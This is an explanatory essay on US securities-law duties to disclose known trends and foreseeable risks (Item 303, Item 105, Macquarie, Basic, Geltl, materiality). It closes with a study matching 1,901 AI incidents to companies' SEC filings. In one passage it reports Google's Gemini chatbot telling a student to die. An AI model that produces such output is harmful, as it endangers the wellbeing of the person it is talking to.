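# Duties to Disclose Foreseeable Risks When Only Regulators Can Enforce Them

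## The duty to report known trends and who can enforce it

United States securities law requires managers of public companies to disclose known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect the company materially. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that writes the disclosure rules, enforces them, and investors can sue over some violations to recover their losses. The U.S. Supreme Court reduced the investors' role in enforcing this duty in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), which held that they cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main antifraud rule, when a company simply says nothing about a known trend. That leaves much of the enforcement to the SEC.

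### Periodic reports and the MD&A

Most US public companies file four periodic reports a year, an annual report on Form 10-K and three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. The largest companies, those with at least $700 million of stock in public hands, must file the annual report within 60 days of the end of the year and each quarterly report within 40 days of the end of the quarter, according to the SEC's *Form 10-K*. A company must also file a current report, Form 8-K, when any of certain listed events occurs, usually within four business days (SEC, *How to Read an 8-K*). A slow change in a market doesn't happen on a particular date, so it seldom triggers an 8-K. If a company reports the change at all, it will usually do so in a periodic report.

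Financial statements alone do not show whether last year's profit is likely to recur or depended on a contract that ended in December. In Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), management explains why the numbers changed and what may change them next. According to the SEC's *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021), the release that put the rule into its current form, the objective of MD&A is to give readers the material information they need to judge the company's finances and operating results. BCLP's *SEC Simplifies MD&A and Related Financial Disclosure Requirements* notes that this includes events and uncertainties known to management that are reasonably likely to make the reported figures a poor guide to future ones. A company cannot comply by simply restating its accounts in words. If sales held steady only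 because a price rise offset a fall in the number of units sold, and both changes were material, management has to explain both.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting a company file one semiannual report, on a new Form 10-S, in place of three quarterly ones, which could delay the disclosure of known trends. The agency's chair, Paul Atkins, in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026), presented the option as an incentive for companies to go public and stay public. The new form would have the same content as the 10-Q, including MD&A, according to Mondaq's *SEC Publishes Proposing Release on Semiannual Reporting*. If managers of a large company whose year ends in December learn of a damaging trend in early March, just after filing the 10-K, the current rules require the company to disclose it by about 10 May. With a semiannual report and the same 40 days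 to file it, the company could wait until about 9 August. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), expects final rules on the more advanced of the SEC's proposals in early 2027. It also describes what looks like a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements, so the wording of the two rules below may change.

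### What Item 303 requires

Item 303 of Regulation S-K, which the SEC adopted in 1982, sets out what the MD&A must contain. Its central passage, on results of operations, requires a company to describe "known trends or uncertainties" that have had, or are "reasonably likely" to have, a material effect, good or bad, on its sales, revenue or income from continuing operations. *After the Supreme Court's Macquarie Decision, are Public Companies Off the Hook* (Chivers and Dannhauser, 2024) quotes similar requirements for liquidity (whether the company will have the cash to meet its obligations) and capital resources.

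Three terms in that passage limit the duty. A trend is "known" if management is aware of it. The threshold for "reasonably likely" is higher than "remote" but lower than "more likely than not." A fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to care about it when deciding what to do with the shares. In 1989 guidance, the SEC gave examples such as falling product prices, a shrinking market share, changes in insurance coverage, and a large contract that the other party will probably not renew.

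Item 303 covers a trend that endangers people outside the company only to the extent that the trend is reasonably likely to affect the company's own results, cash or capital.

Because managers' predictions will sometimes be wrong, an instruction to Item 303 places any forward-looking information under a safe harbor, a rule that shields a defined kind of statement from liability.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well companies comply, because a filing that omits a known trend does not show the omission. The record behind the 2021 release offers weak evidence that compliance was patchy. The SEC was dropping a requirement for a five-year table of key figures, reasoning in part that Item 303 would still bring material trends to light. A few commenters objected that they had not seen companies provide trend disclosure in the MD&A to any significant extent. The SEC dropped the requirement anyway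 and repeated its earlier guidance on the importance of trends. The commenters wanted to keep the table, and they offered an impression rather than a count. But they objected when the federal appeals court for New York still let investors sue over such omissions, so if compliance was patchy then, the Supreme Court's later decision did not cause it.

### The same fact under Item 303 and under Item 105

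Companies also disclose bad news in the risk factors section of their periodic reports. Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss the material factors that make buying its securities "speculative or risky" and to explain concisely how each risk affects it. According to the text in FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*, the company should put risks that could apply to any business at the end, under a separate heading, and must add a summary of no more than two pages if the discussion exceeds 15 pages.

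Disclosure under Item 303 depends on what management knows and expects. Item 105 covers what could go wrong, with no probability threshold and no requirement that anyone at the company has seen the risk begin to materialise.

The Supreme Court case involving Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation illustrates the difference. The company owned a subsidiary that stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, a refinery by-product with a sulfur content close to 3 percent. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, adopted IMO 2020, a regulation that capped the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5 percent by 2020. If the cap reduced demand for No. 6 fuel oil, demand for tanks to store it would also fall.

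The company might have written a risk factor like this invented one: "New environmental rules may reduce demand for products that our customers store, which could lower our revenue." That would have been true whatever the managers privately thought, and almost as true of any other storage business. A good risk factor would at least have named IMO 2020. An Item 303 discussion would have had to start from what the managers knew about the cap's fixed date, how much of the storage capacity held No. 6 oil, and when those customers' contracts ran out. If those facts made a material loss of revenue reasonably likely, the MD&A had to include it.

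Macquarie did not discuss IMO 2020 in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that its customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the No. 6 market had declined, and its share price fell 41 percent. Courts have not settled whether Item 303 required Macquarie to disclose the expected effects of IMO 2020. The trial court dismissed the investors' suit, and the appeals court revived it based on their allegations. The U.S. Supreme Court then vacated the appeals court's ruling because of the limits of Rule 10b-5, without deciding what Item 303 required.

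Risk factors have also grown so long that a reader can hardly pick out the entries that worry management. When the SEC extended the requirement to annual and quarterly reports in 2005, commissioners expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night", Atkins recalled, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms*. The risk factors are now among the longest sections of the annual report, probably because adding a risk takes only a paragraph and leaving one out may lead to a lawsuit. Item 303 is harder to satisfy by adding text, because it requires managers to separate what they expect from everything that might conceivably happen.

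### What the SEC can obtain, and what investors can

The SEC both writes these rules and enforces them. By statute it must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years, and its staff may review some companies' reports more often, according to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K*. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires companies to file reports that follow the SEC's rules, so leaving a required trend out of the MD&A is a violation even if no one lost money because of it. The SEC can seek civil penalties, injunctions (court orders against further violations) and, in serious cases, orders barring individuals from serving as officers or directors of public companies.

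Investors usually sue as a class to recover damages, which is money for the losses they suffered. One or a few of them bring the case on behalf of everyone who bought the shares while the company was allegedly misleading the market. In the Macquarie case, the lead plaintiff was an investor called Moab Partners. These classes usually sue under Rule 10b-5. Neither the rule nor the statute behind it mentions a private suit for damages, but courts inferred the right to bring one decades ago, and the Supreme Court has since treated that right as beyond dispute.

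Partida (2025), in *Reviving a Rule 10b-5 Private Action for MD&A Violations After Macquarie*, counts ten elements that a plaintiff must prove to recover under that right. Among them, the plaintiff must have bought or sold the security, the defendant must have acted with scienter (intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness about it), and the plaintiff must have relied on the deception and lost money because of it. A private plaintiff suing over a missing trend must therefore prove fraud, while the SEC need only show that the report was incomplete.

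Private investors and the SEC also find their cases differently. Class actions tend to follow a fall in the share price, because without one investors have little to recover. American Home Products failed for more than three years to disclose heart problems that clinical studies of two of its weight-loss drugs had revealed. When the news came out and the company acted on it, the share price barely moved, and the investors' suit failed. A regulator could in principle have acted on the silence alone. But the SEC has roughly 4,700 exchange-listed companies to watch, and Partida considers its enforcement of Item 303 inconsistent. He regards the two cases he names as the best known, against Caterpillar and Under Armour, as extreme. However, he is arguing for the return of private suits, and two well-known cases are weak evidence of how the SEC handles the rest. Chivers and Dannhauser, who advise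 companies, take the SEC's remaining power seriously enough to warn clients against relaxing their MD&A disclosures.

### Public-only enforcement

A private right of action is an injured person's legal power to sue over the breach of a rule. Under public-only enforcement, government bodies enforce a duty and nobody has a private right of action for its breach. A duty can end up with public-only enforcement, or something close to it, in quite different ways.

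Sometimes the legislature rules out private suits from the start by creating a duty in a statute and giving only a named public official the power to enforce it. The reporting duties in California's and New York's laws on frontier AI developers work this way.

Court decisions have left Item 303 enforceable only by regulators when a company's only failure is to leave a known trend out of an ordinary periodic report. The regulation does not mention private suits, and in *Oran v. Stafford*, the American Home Products case, a federal appeals court held that it creates no private right to sue, adding that every court to consider the point had agreed. Investors could still argue that omitting the trend was fraud under Rule 10b-5. Appeals courts disagreed about that argument until *Macquarie* rejected it for pure omissions, where a company says nothing on the subject and its silence makes no other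 statement misleading. Investors can still sue if the silence turns something else the company said into a half-truth, and they can sue over material omissions of required information in the registration statements that companies file when they sell new securities.

Private parties have a legal right to enforce some duties but seldom can in practice. Rule 10b-5 shows how this happens. Since the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors have had to set out the alleged fraud in detail and plead facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, normally before they can demand the company's internal documents. They have two years to sue, and no claim survives past five. Such a duty is not strictly public-only, but the regulator may be the only enforcer a company has reason to fear. Atkins has named securities litigation reform as one of his aims, though according to A&O Shearman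 the SEC has yet to propose anything substantial.

These differences affect what researchers can learn from the evidence. When a court decision removes private suits on a known date, researchers can compare companies' behaviour before and after it, which they can't do when a statute never allowed private suits. Where suits are difficult but possible, some still go forward, so private plaintiffs account for part of any deterrence observed.

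The securities rules bear on three questions beyond securities law. Does a duty to report known trends work when the people it protects cannot sue over an omission? How does a regulator enforce that duty alone when the breach is something missing from a document? What threshold of probability and harm should trigger a report for risks from frontier AI, the most capable models of their time?

Frontier AI now raises these questions because developers may discover a dangerous capability in their own testing well before outsiders can, and lawmakers have begun to require them to report under rules that only public officials can enforce. Many of the people exposed to the danger own no shares in these companies, so a duty to protect investors would do little for them even if private suits were fully restored.

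## When a risk is known and reasonably likely

A company that did not disclose a danger can defend itself under Item 303 by arguing either that nobody in management knew of it, or that management knew and reasonably judged it too unlikely to report.

### Whose knowledge counts

The SEC's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (1989), the fullest official account of the duty, limits it to what is "presently known to management". A company therefore has to find out what its management knows before writing the MD&A. In a 2016 case against the government contractor SAIC, the federal appeals court for New York held that a company does not breach Item 303 merely because it should have known of a trend.

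Management can know about an uncertainty without knowing how it will end. In one of the SEC's examples, a company has a large government contract that is about to expire. The company cannot tell whether the government will renew it, but the uncertainty is known because the company has learned that a competitor can do the work for less, or because the government has warned that it may not renew. A general feeling that customers may leave one day does not count as a known uncertainty, because the SEC lets companies choose whether to predict trends that have not begun.

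Suppose engineers at a mining company find a weakness in the waste dam at its biggest mine and record it in a maintenance report that nobody outside the mine reads. Courts often treat a company as knowing whatever its employees learn on the job. But Item 303 refers to management, so the company has a good argument that, for this purpose, it does not yet know about the weakness. On that reading, a company that is worse at passing information up to management has less to disclose.

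Disclosure controls, the procedures by which a company collects information that it may have to report, close much of this gap. SEC rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 require public companies to maintain controls that bring such information to senior managers in time for them to decide whether to disclose it. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must evaluate the controls every quarter. The mining company might require its engineers to report every serious defect to a committee of lawyers, accountants and operating managers that meets before each filing. Without such a channel, the company could breach the rules even if no manager had heard of the dam. In 2021 the SEC penalised the title insurer First American on this ground, because its security staff had known of a flaw in its systems for months before its executives learned how long the flaw had gone unrepaired.

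The rule also has a gap. It applies to information that a company must disclose, and Item 303 does not strictly require a company to disclose a trend unknown to management. The SEC dealt with this in 2002 by advising that the controls should also capture information that managers need to decide whether a risk calls for disclosure. Even so, a penalty for poor controls comes after the fact, and it punishes the company for lacking a way to get that information to managers, not for failing to disclose the risk from the dam.

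Knowledge is also different from scienter. If the chief financial officer learns from the engineers' report that the dam is weak, honestly but carelessly concludes that it will hold, and omits the weakness from the MD&A, the company may have breached Item 303 even though she did not intend to deceive anyone. If the chief executive orders the engineers to stop sending reports because he would rather not know, he may have acted with scienter without ever learning that the dam is weak.

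It can be hard to say when an engineering problem became a business risk. Partida describes how NVIDIA learned of weak solder joints in some of its chips and filed periodic reports for nearly two years without mentioning them. In 2008 the company estimated the cost at $150 million to $200 million. Saying that NVIDIA knew could mean that technicians had seen chips fail, or that executives understood how many would fail and who would pay. The federal appeals court for the western states did not have to resolve that question under Item 303, because it held that violating Item 303 does not create a duty to disclose under Rule 10b-5.

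### What Caterpillar's managers told the board

In the case that led to the SEC's 1992 order against Caterpillar, a construction machinery maker, a board meeting showed what management knew. *In the Matter of Caterpillar Inc*, Pfotenhauer's summary for law students, reports that the company's Brazilian subsidiary accounted for 23 percent of the group's net profits in 1989. Unusual items had raised the subsidiary's profit, including currency translation gains, export subsidies, interest income and tax losses carried over from earlier years. Caterpillar published only consolidated accounts, so readers could not see how much of the group's profit came from Brazil or how fragile that profit was.

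By February 1990, two weeks before Caterpillar filed its annual report, managers knew that the Brazilian subsidiary's results were hard to predict and that it might not repeat its 1989 profit. A new Brazilian government, which promised to end hyperinflation, was due to take office in March. At a February board meeting, managers told the directors that Brazil had a very large effect on the whole group's 1990 forecast.

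Caterpillar's annual report contained no such warning. The next quarterly report mentioned only "uncertainties" in Brazil, according to IR Magazine's *Revamping MD&A* (2004). In June 1990 the company announced that its profit for the year would be well below its forecast, largely because of Brazil, and its shares fell sharply.

The SEC concluded that both reports had breached Item 303. It was enough that Caterpillar's managers knew they could not count on the Brazilian profit and that it could change the whole group's result. They did not have to know that it would disappear. The single word in the quarterly report did not help, because investors who didn't know that Brazil had supplied nearly a quarter of the profit could not see why uncertainty there mattered.

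The SEC did not accuse Caterpillar of fraud or fine it, but ordered the company to maintain procedures for complying with Item 303, ten years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required disclosure controls generally. Caterpillar settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning. The evidence was also unusually clear. If the managers had discussed Brazil only in conversation, the SEC would have had a harder time showing what they knew, and a company may draw the wrong lesson from this and write less down.

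### The two-step test of 1989

The SEC wrote the 1989 guidance after its staff had examined how companies were complying. In the first phase, the staff looked at 218 companies in 12 industries and sent comments to 206. In the second, it looked at 141 and wrote to 139. By the time the guidance appeared, 125 of these companies had amended their filings, and more than half of the amendments added substance to the MD&A. These counts are better evidence of patchy compliance than commenters' impressions 30 years later, although the staff had picked the industries and some of its letters only asked for more information.

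The SEC concluded that companies needed help in telling the predictions they must make from those they may make. It gave them a test with two steps, which management applies to each trend, event or uncertainty that it knows about:

1. Management considers whether the event is likely to happen. If it determines that the event is not reasonably likely, the company does not have to disclose it.
2. If management cannot make that determination, it assumes that the event will happen and evaluates the consequences objectively. The company must then disclose the event unless management determines that a material effect is not reasonably likely.

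The phrase "cannot make that determination" covers both managers who think the event is likely and managers who have no idea whether it is. In either case, the company must assume the event will happen and disclose it unless it can rule out a material effect. Critics later complained that this required companies to prove a negative.

One of the SEC's sample disclosures shows that the duty can begin while regulations are still only proposed. An invented company reports that a law passed in 1987 may require it to fit safety equipment to its vehicles by the end of 1991, and that the regulations proposed under the law, if adopted, would cost it about $30 million over three years. Macquarie's position in 2016 was more definite, because the sulfur cap was already final.

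The guidance requires each of management's determinations to be "objectively reasonable" when management makes it. A sincere belief is therefore not enough, but a reasonable forecast that proves wrong is not a violation. The SEC also said that when a filing shows a material change in a company's results, and earlier filings did not discuss the likelihood of that change, its staff will ask what the company knew when it made those earlier filings. This works for trends that have already hurt results, but it will seldom reveal a danger like the mining company's dam before the dam fails.

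### How the SEC restated the threshold in 2020

Different parts of Item 303 used to have different thresholds. Companies had to describe trends that they "reasonably expected" to affect revenue, but they had to disclose a change in the relationship between costs and revenue only if they knew of events that "will cause" it. In November 2020 the SEC adopted amendments that made "reasonably likely" the threshold throughout. A company that has good reason to expect higher wages must now disclose this before the increase is certain, if the effect would be material.

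Several commenters had complained that the two-step test was unclear. The American Bar Association proposed a version in which management would assess an event's effect only if it reasonably expected the event to occur. The SEC (2021) refused because that version would not account for cases in which management cannot tell whether the event is likely. In those cases, management would have had no expectation and so nothing to disclose.

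The SEC also refused to replace "reasonably likely" with "reasonably expects". It wanted companies to determine objectively how likely an event is, rather than show that their expectation was reasonable. The amended rule nevertheless says that likelihood depends on "management's assessment". Managers make the judgement, but the SEC can challenge it by pointing to facts they ignored.

The SEC's accompanying explanation could have been clearer about the required probability. It said that companies need not disclose remote events, and that the SEC had set no percentage. A company must disclose an event that is likely to happen and would probably have a material effect. The SEC added that companies should also disclose an event that is "not remote", or whose likelihood management cannot assess, if it would probably have a material effect if it occurred and a reasonable investor would find the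 omission important.

Under the 1989 test, management could probably determine that an event with a 10 percent chance was not reasonably likely and stop there. The 2020 explanation, read literally, would have management go on to ask whether investors would care, because 10 percent is more than remote. The law firm Locke Lord read the change as favourable to companies, saying the SEC had reaffirmed the two-step test but had given companies somewhat more leeway in deciding whether a non-remote trend matters to investors. Both readings may be right, since managers could have to assess the importance of more events but have more discretion in doing so. The SEC maintained that the standard was consistent with its longstanding guidance.

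### Three other ways to combine probability and harm

#### Basic v. Levinson

The bar association had also suggested that the SEC adopt the test from *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, a 1988 U.S. Supreme Court decision. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger while it was in talks with Combustion Engineering, which later bought it at a higher price. Investors who had sold their shares after the denials sued under Rule 10b-5, and the Court had to decide when merger talks that may fail become material.

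It held that the answer depends on balancing the probability that the event will occur against its anticipated magnitude for the company. The Court gave no formula, but the idea is close to an expected value:

expected loss = probability × size of the loss

A large loss can therefore make up for a small probability, but generally not under Item 303, which requires both that the event be likely enough and that its effect be large enough.

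In a footnote to the 1989 guidance, the SEC called Basic's test "inapposite" to Item 303, which has its own standard. The same guidance exempted preliminary merger talks, the kind of event at issue in Basic. The SEC acknowledged that one could read Item 303 as covering such talks, but it had never applied the rule that way. A company may leave them out of the MD&A if it believes that mentioning them would endanger the deal, it has not already disclosed them, and no other rule requires disclosure.

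In 2020 the SEC again rejected Basic's test, for two reasons. First, the test could lead companies to disclose events that are unlikely but would have large effects. Second, it is hard to apply when nobody can estimate the probability, timing or size of the effect, whereas the parties to a merger can often estimate all three. The difficulty of estimating is real, but the first reason is a choice about which risks investors should hear about, and it leaves out unlikely disasters.

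#### Geltl v Daimler

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar trade-off in *Geltl v Daimler* (2012). In May 2005 DaimlerChrysler's chief executive, Jürgen Schrempp, told the chairman of its supervisory board that he was thinking of leaving early. The company announced his departure at the end of July, and its share price rose. Markus Geltl, who had sold his shares before the announcement, sued for the gain he had missed.

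EU law required listed companies to publish inside information as soon as possible, but information about a future event counted only if the event "may reasonably be expected" to occur. A German court asked whether a bigger effect on the share price would lower the probability required. The EU court held that it would not, and that there must be a realistic prospect of the event occurring, though the probability need not be high. The law required both that the information be precise and that it be likely to affect the price significantly, and the court reasoned that these conditions would no longer be separate if a large price effect could excuse a low probability.

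Once an event has a realistic prospect of occurring, investors will consider both its likelihood and its impact, which helps to determine whether the information would move the price. In the EU, however, a large potential impact cannot make up for the lack of a realistic prospect.

#### The accounting scale

Since 1975, American accountants have classified possible losses from existing conditions, such as a pending lawsuit, by how likely they are. A loss is *probable* if it is likely to occur, *remote* if the chance is slight, and *reasonably possible* if the chance is in between. A company must deduct a probable loss from its profit if it can reasonably estimate the amount. It describes a reasonably possible loss in the notes to its accounts, and it can usually ignore a remote one. But a company that has guaranteed someone else's debt must disclose the guarantee even if it will almost certainly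 never have to pay.

The accounting rules attach no percentages to these words. "Reasonably likely" in Item 303 falls somewhere inside the wide range that accountants call "reasonably possible," so it matches none of the accounting terms. A company with a 15 percent chance of losing a major lawsuit would probably have to describe the case in its notes, but could still argue that the 1989 test did not require it to discuss the case in the MD&A.

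### A 3 percent chance of losing 60 percent

Suppose the engineers' report has reached the mining company's head office. The company is worth $10 billion. The engineers estimate a 3 percent chance that the dam will fail in any given year, and a failure would destroy 60 percent of the company's value, or $6 billion. The expected loss is therefore $180 million a year, or 1.8 percent of the company's value. The tests give different answers for the coming year.

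| Test | Does the company have to disclose the risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step test of 1989 | No | Management can reasonably determine that a failure is not reasonably likely, so the size of the loss never comes into it |
| Restatement of 2020 | Probably not | A failure is probably remote; if 3 percent counts as more than remote, the company should disclose it |
| *Basic* | The risk is probably material | An expected loss of $180 million a year would matter to most investors |
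| *Geltl* | Probably not | A 3 percent chance is hardly a realistic prospect, and the size of the loss cannot change that |
| Accounting scale | Probably not | The chance is slight |

Even under *Basic*, the company would not necessarily have to disclose the dam's risk, because the decision defines what is material but does not create a duty to speak. The company could stay silent unless another rule required disclosure or the omission turned something it had said into a half-truth. The risk belongs in the risk factors section, because Item 105 has no minimum probability.

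If the company could insure the dam for exactly the expected loss, it would pay $180 million a year. A company worth $10 billion at 20 times earnings makes $500 million a year, so the premium would take 36 percent of its profit. The company would find it hard to leave a premium that large out of the MD&A. But if it carries the same risk without insurance, it has no premium to explain and may not have to discuss the risk there at all.

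Whether a failure is reasonably likely also depends on how far ahead managers look. If nobody repairs the dam and the yearly risk stays the same, the chance of at least one failure is about 14 percent over five years and 26 percent over ten. After 23 years a failure is more likely than not. A commenter asked the SEC in 2020 how far ahead managers should look, and the SEC declined to name a period because the right one depends on the facts. A manager who looks one year ahead can call the failure remote, but one who looks ten years ahead would find it hard to do so.

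Item 303 may also lead the company to disclose part of the risk indirectly, through its spending plans. If the engineers recommend a repair costing $400 million, the company knows of a large demand on its cash. Under the 1989 guidance, a company must disclose material spending needed to continue its current growth, even if it has not signed a contract. If it decides not to spend the money, it must disclose the resulting uncertainty about its growth when the effect is reasonably likely to be material. Investors might therefore learn that the company will spend $400 million on a dam but not that the dam's failure could cost $6 billion.

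Courts have often described Item 303 as broader than Rule 10b-5. According to Partida, the federal appeals court in Atlanta called it a "more sweeping disclosure obligation". It is broader in that it requires companies to disclose information where Rule 10b-5 does not. But each test for which risks are important enough covers some risks that the other doesn't. For unlikely disasters, the *Basic* test has the lower threshold.

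### When nobody can state a probability

The dam might be of a new design, with no history of failures to learn from. One engineer guesses that the yearly chance of failure is 0.1 percent, another guesses 20 percent, and neither can justify their estimate. Management knows about the weakness and that a failure would cost $6 billion.

Here the 1989 test requires disclosure. Management cannot determine that a failure is not reasonably likely, so it must assume that the dam will fail, and it could not then rule out a material effect. The 2020 restatement leads to the same result, since no reasonable investor would think the loss of 60 percent of the company unimportant. The SEC's guidance gives a similar example under the Superfund law, which lets the government make companies pay to clean up hazardous waste. The government has correctly named a company as potentially responsible for three sites,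 but the company does not yet know how much the work will cost, whether other polluters will share the bill or whether its insurance will cover it. Because management cannot determine that a material effect is not reasonably likely, the company must disclose its position and give figures as far as it practicably can.

Where the accounting rules apply, they also favor disclosure. A company that cannot call an existing exposure remote will usually have to describe it in a note, and if it cannot estimate the loss, the note must say so. The company would have a stronger case for silence in the EU, because someone would have to show that a failure was a realistic prospect on the facts available at the time.

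*Basic* gives the least help, because there is no probability to multiply. A court could still ask how likely a failure would have to be before it mattered. If investors would care about an expected loss of 1 percent of the company's value each year, then a possible loss of 60 percent matters at any yearly probability above about 1.7 percent. The engineers would then only need to agree on whether the chance was above or below that threshold, which is easier than agreeing on a figure, though in this example they could not do even that.

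The two-step test is therefore stricter for a company that knows less about the likelihood. The mining company can probably leave the dam out of its MD&A if it has a sound estimate of 3 percent, but has to include it if it has no sound estimate. This gives the company a good reason to study the dam, but also a reason to prefer consultants who produce low numbers. The requirement of objective reasonableness is the main protection against that. If the engineers' guesses run from 0.1 percent to 20 percent, management cannot simply adopt the lowest.

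## What makes a risk material, and to whom

If the weak dam failed, it would cost the mining company's shareholders $6 billion and could kill the people who live below it. Under US securities law, only the shareholders' loss makes the risk material. A company so large that the loss hardly showed in its results might have nothing to report, even though the people below would be in the same danger.

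### The reasonable investor

The U.S. Supreme Court settled the definition in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC's voting shares and then proposed to acquire the whole business, which required a vote by TSC's shareholders. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the document asking for their votes left out facts about how much control National already had. The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this bar too low, because managers who feared lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, the standard that Item 303 now uses. In 1988, *Basic* extended the test to people who buy and sell shares.

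The Court also described a missing fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information, so materiality depends on what investors already know. The sulfur cap that threatened Macquarie's business was public. The investors complained that they could not tell how much of the company's storage depended on No. 6 fuel oil, and disclosing that share would have added far more to the mix than mentioning the cap.

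Many accountants treat an error in a company's accounts as immaterial if it changes a figure such as net income by less than 5 percent. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (1999), usually called SAB 99, the SEC's staff accepted 5 percent as a starting point but warned companies and auditors not to rely on it alone. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, raises managers' pay or conceals an unlawful transaction. Suppose the mining company earns $485 million but reports $500 million. The error is only about 3 percent, but if analysts had forecast $490 million, it hides the fact that the company missed their forecast. SAB 99 is guidance on errors in financial statements and does not directly govern risk disclosures, but the same reasoning suits them.

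In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a company's argument that reports of harm from its product could not be material until there were enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning too many to put down to chance. Matrixx sold a cold remedy called Zicam, which accounted for about 70 percent of its sales. Investors alleged that doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and that Matrixx went on predicting growth without mentioning them. The Court reasoned that doctors and drug regulators often act on weaker evidence, and so might a reasonable investor. A few complaints will not always be material, because a court must also consider who made them, what they contain and the circumstances. But a company cannot wait for a statistical test before it treats a danger as material. This matters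 for a dam of a new design or a new kind of AI system, where there may be too little data for such a test.

The injuries in *Matrixx* were material because the company depended on Zicam. If a drug company with a thousand products had sold it, the patients would have suffered just as much, but investors would have had much less reason to care.

### Whether harm to others comes back as a cost

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of materiality. Under financial materiality, the US approach, a company reports the risks that matter to its investors. Under impact materiality, it reports the risks its activities pose to other people, even if those risks never cost it anything. European sustainability reporting requires both, an approach called double materiality, but none of the ten topics in its standards specifically addresses AI.

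Supporters of financial materiality have an argument that would make the choice unimportant. A company that harms people will sooner or later pay for it through lawsuits, fines or lost customers, so a report on everything that could cost the company money will include the serious harms to everyone else. The argument needs four things to be true:

1. Someone can trace the harm to the company.
2. Someone can then make the company pay, by suing it, fining it or taking their business elsewhere.
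3. The company pays roughly in proportion to the harm.
4. The cost is large enough, and comes soon enough, for a reasonable investor to care.

Harm is often difficult to trace to its cause. Suppose the mining company's waste also seeps into a river and makes people downstream ill. Doctors may be able to show that the area has more cancer than expected, but not which cases the mine caused.

Even when everyone knows which company caused a harm, the victims may have no way to make it pay. People downstream of a mine can't boycott it if they were never its customers. Some harms are spread so widely that no individual has a legal claim, and the law protects some defendants. U.S. law, for example, largely shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

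Payments can also be far out of proportion to the harm. If the seepage does $200 million of damage a year and the company has to pay for a tenth of it, the cost is $20 million, or 4 percent of its $500 million profit, while the full damage equals 40 percent. An accountant who used only the 5 percent rule of thumb would leave the matter out. Conversely, a scandal over a minor harm can cost a company more than the damage.

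Shareholders may also escape part of the loss when harm appears late or exceeds what the company can pay. Asbestos makers eventually paid enormous sums, but the diseases often appear decades after exposure, and many of the people who owned the shares when workers breathed in the dust had sold them long before the companies paid. If the dam's collapse did $30 billion of damage, a company worth $10 billion could not pay for all of it. Its shareholders would lose everything, but they would also lose everything in a $10 billion disaster, so the other $20 billion would make no difference to them.

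Defenders can correctly answer that governments could fix most of this with stricter liability and larger fines. But then the argument holds only where other laws already make companies pay for the harm they do.

### What companies disclosed before 1,901 AI incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues tested the argument on AI. They took 9,001 incidents that occurred between January 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases, which draw largely on news reports. They also collected 18,229 SEC filings from the 328 SEC-registered companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in an incident. They used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, to sort the incidents and the companies' risk factors into the same 24 types of risk.

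The researchers then checked whether a company had mentioned the type of risk before the incident, and whether it mentioned that type of risk in its next periodic report or reported the incident in a current filing. They could do this for 1,901 incidents. Most of the others involved no SEC-registered company.

Two November 2024 incidents involving Alphabet show how the matching worked. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had already warned of harmful AI content in its risk factors. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, and Alphabet disclosed no such risk in its filings before or after.

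| | Type of risk disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed afterwards** | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| **Not disclosed afterwards** | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents were of a type that the company did not disclose at either time, and the disclosure rate depended heavily on who bore the harm. Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, in which an AI system made errors, broke down or came under attack. They did so for 2 percent (four of 169) of "social system harms", which include disinformation, surveillance, the concentration of power, and damage to the news and information that a society relies on. The rates for discrimination and privacy incidents, where victims can sometimes sue or complain to a regulator, fell in between.

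The pattern fits the objections to the argument. No individual has an obvious claim against a company for weakening a country's press. Similarly, in most of the fraud incidents, someone else had misused the company's system, for instance to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook, so the loss fell on the victims and seldom on the platform. Companies had disclosed no risk of that type for 42 percent of the fraud incidents. Company size probably matters too, because an incident that would alarm a small company's investors may be trivial to Amazon's. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple before 12 of 72, although some of these incidents hurt the companies themselves.

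When companies disclosed failures in their AI systems, they tended to describe harm only to themselves. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the AI safety and reliability category, the matching passages named only the company as harmed.

#### How far to trust the contrast

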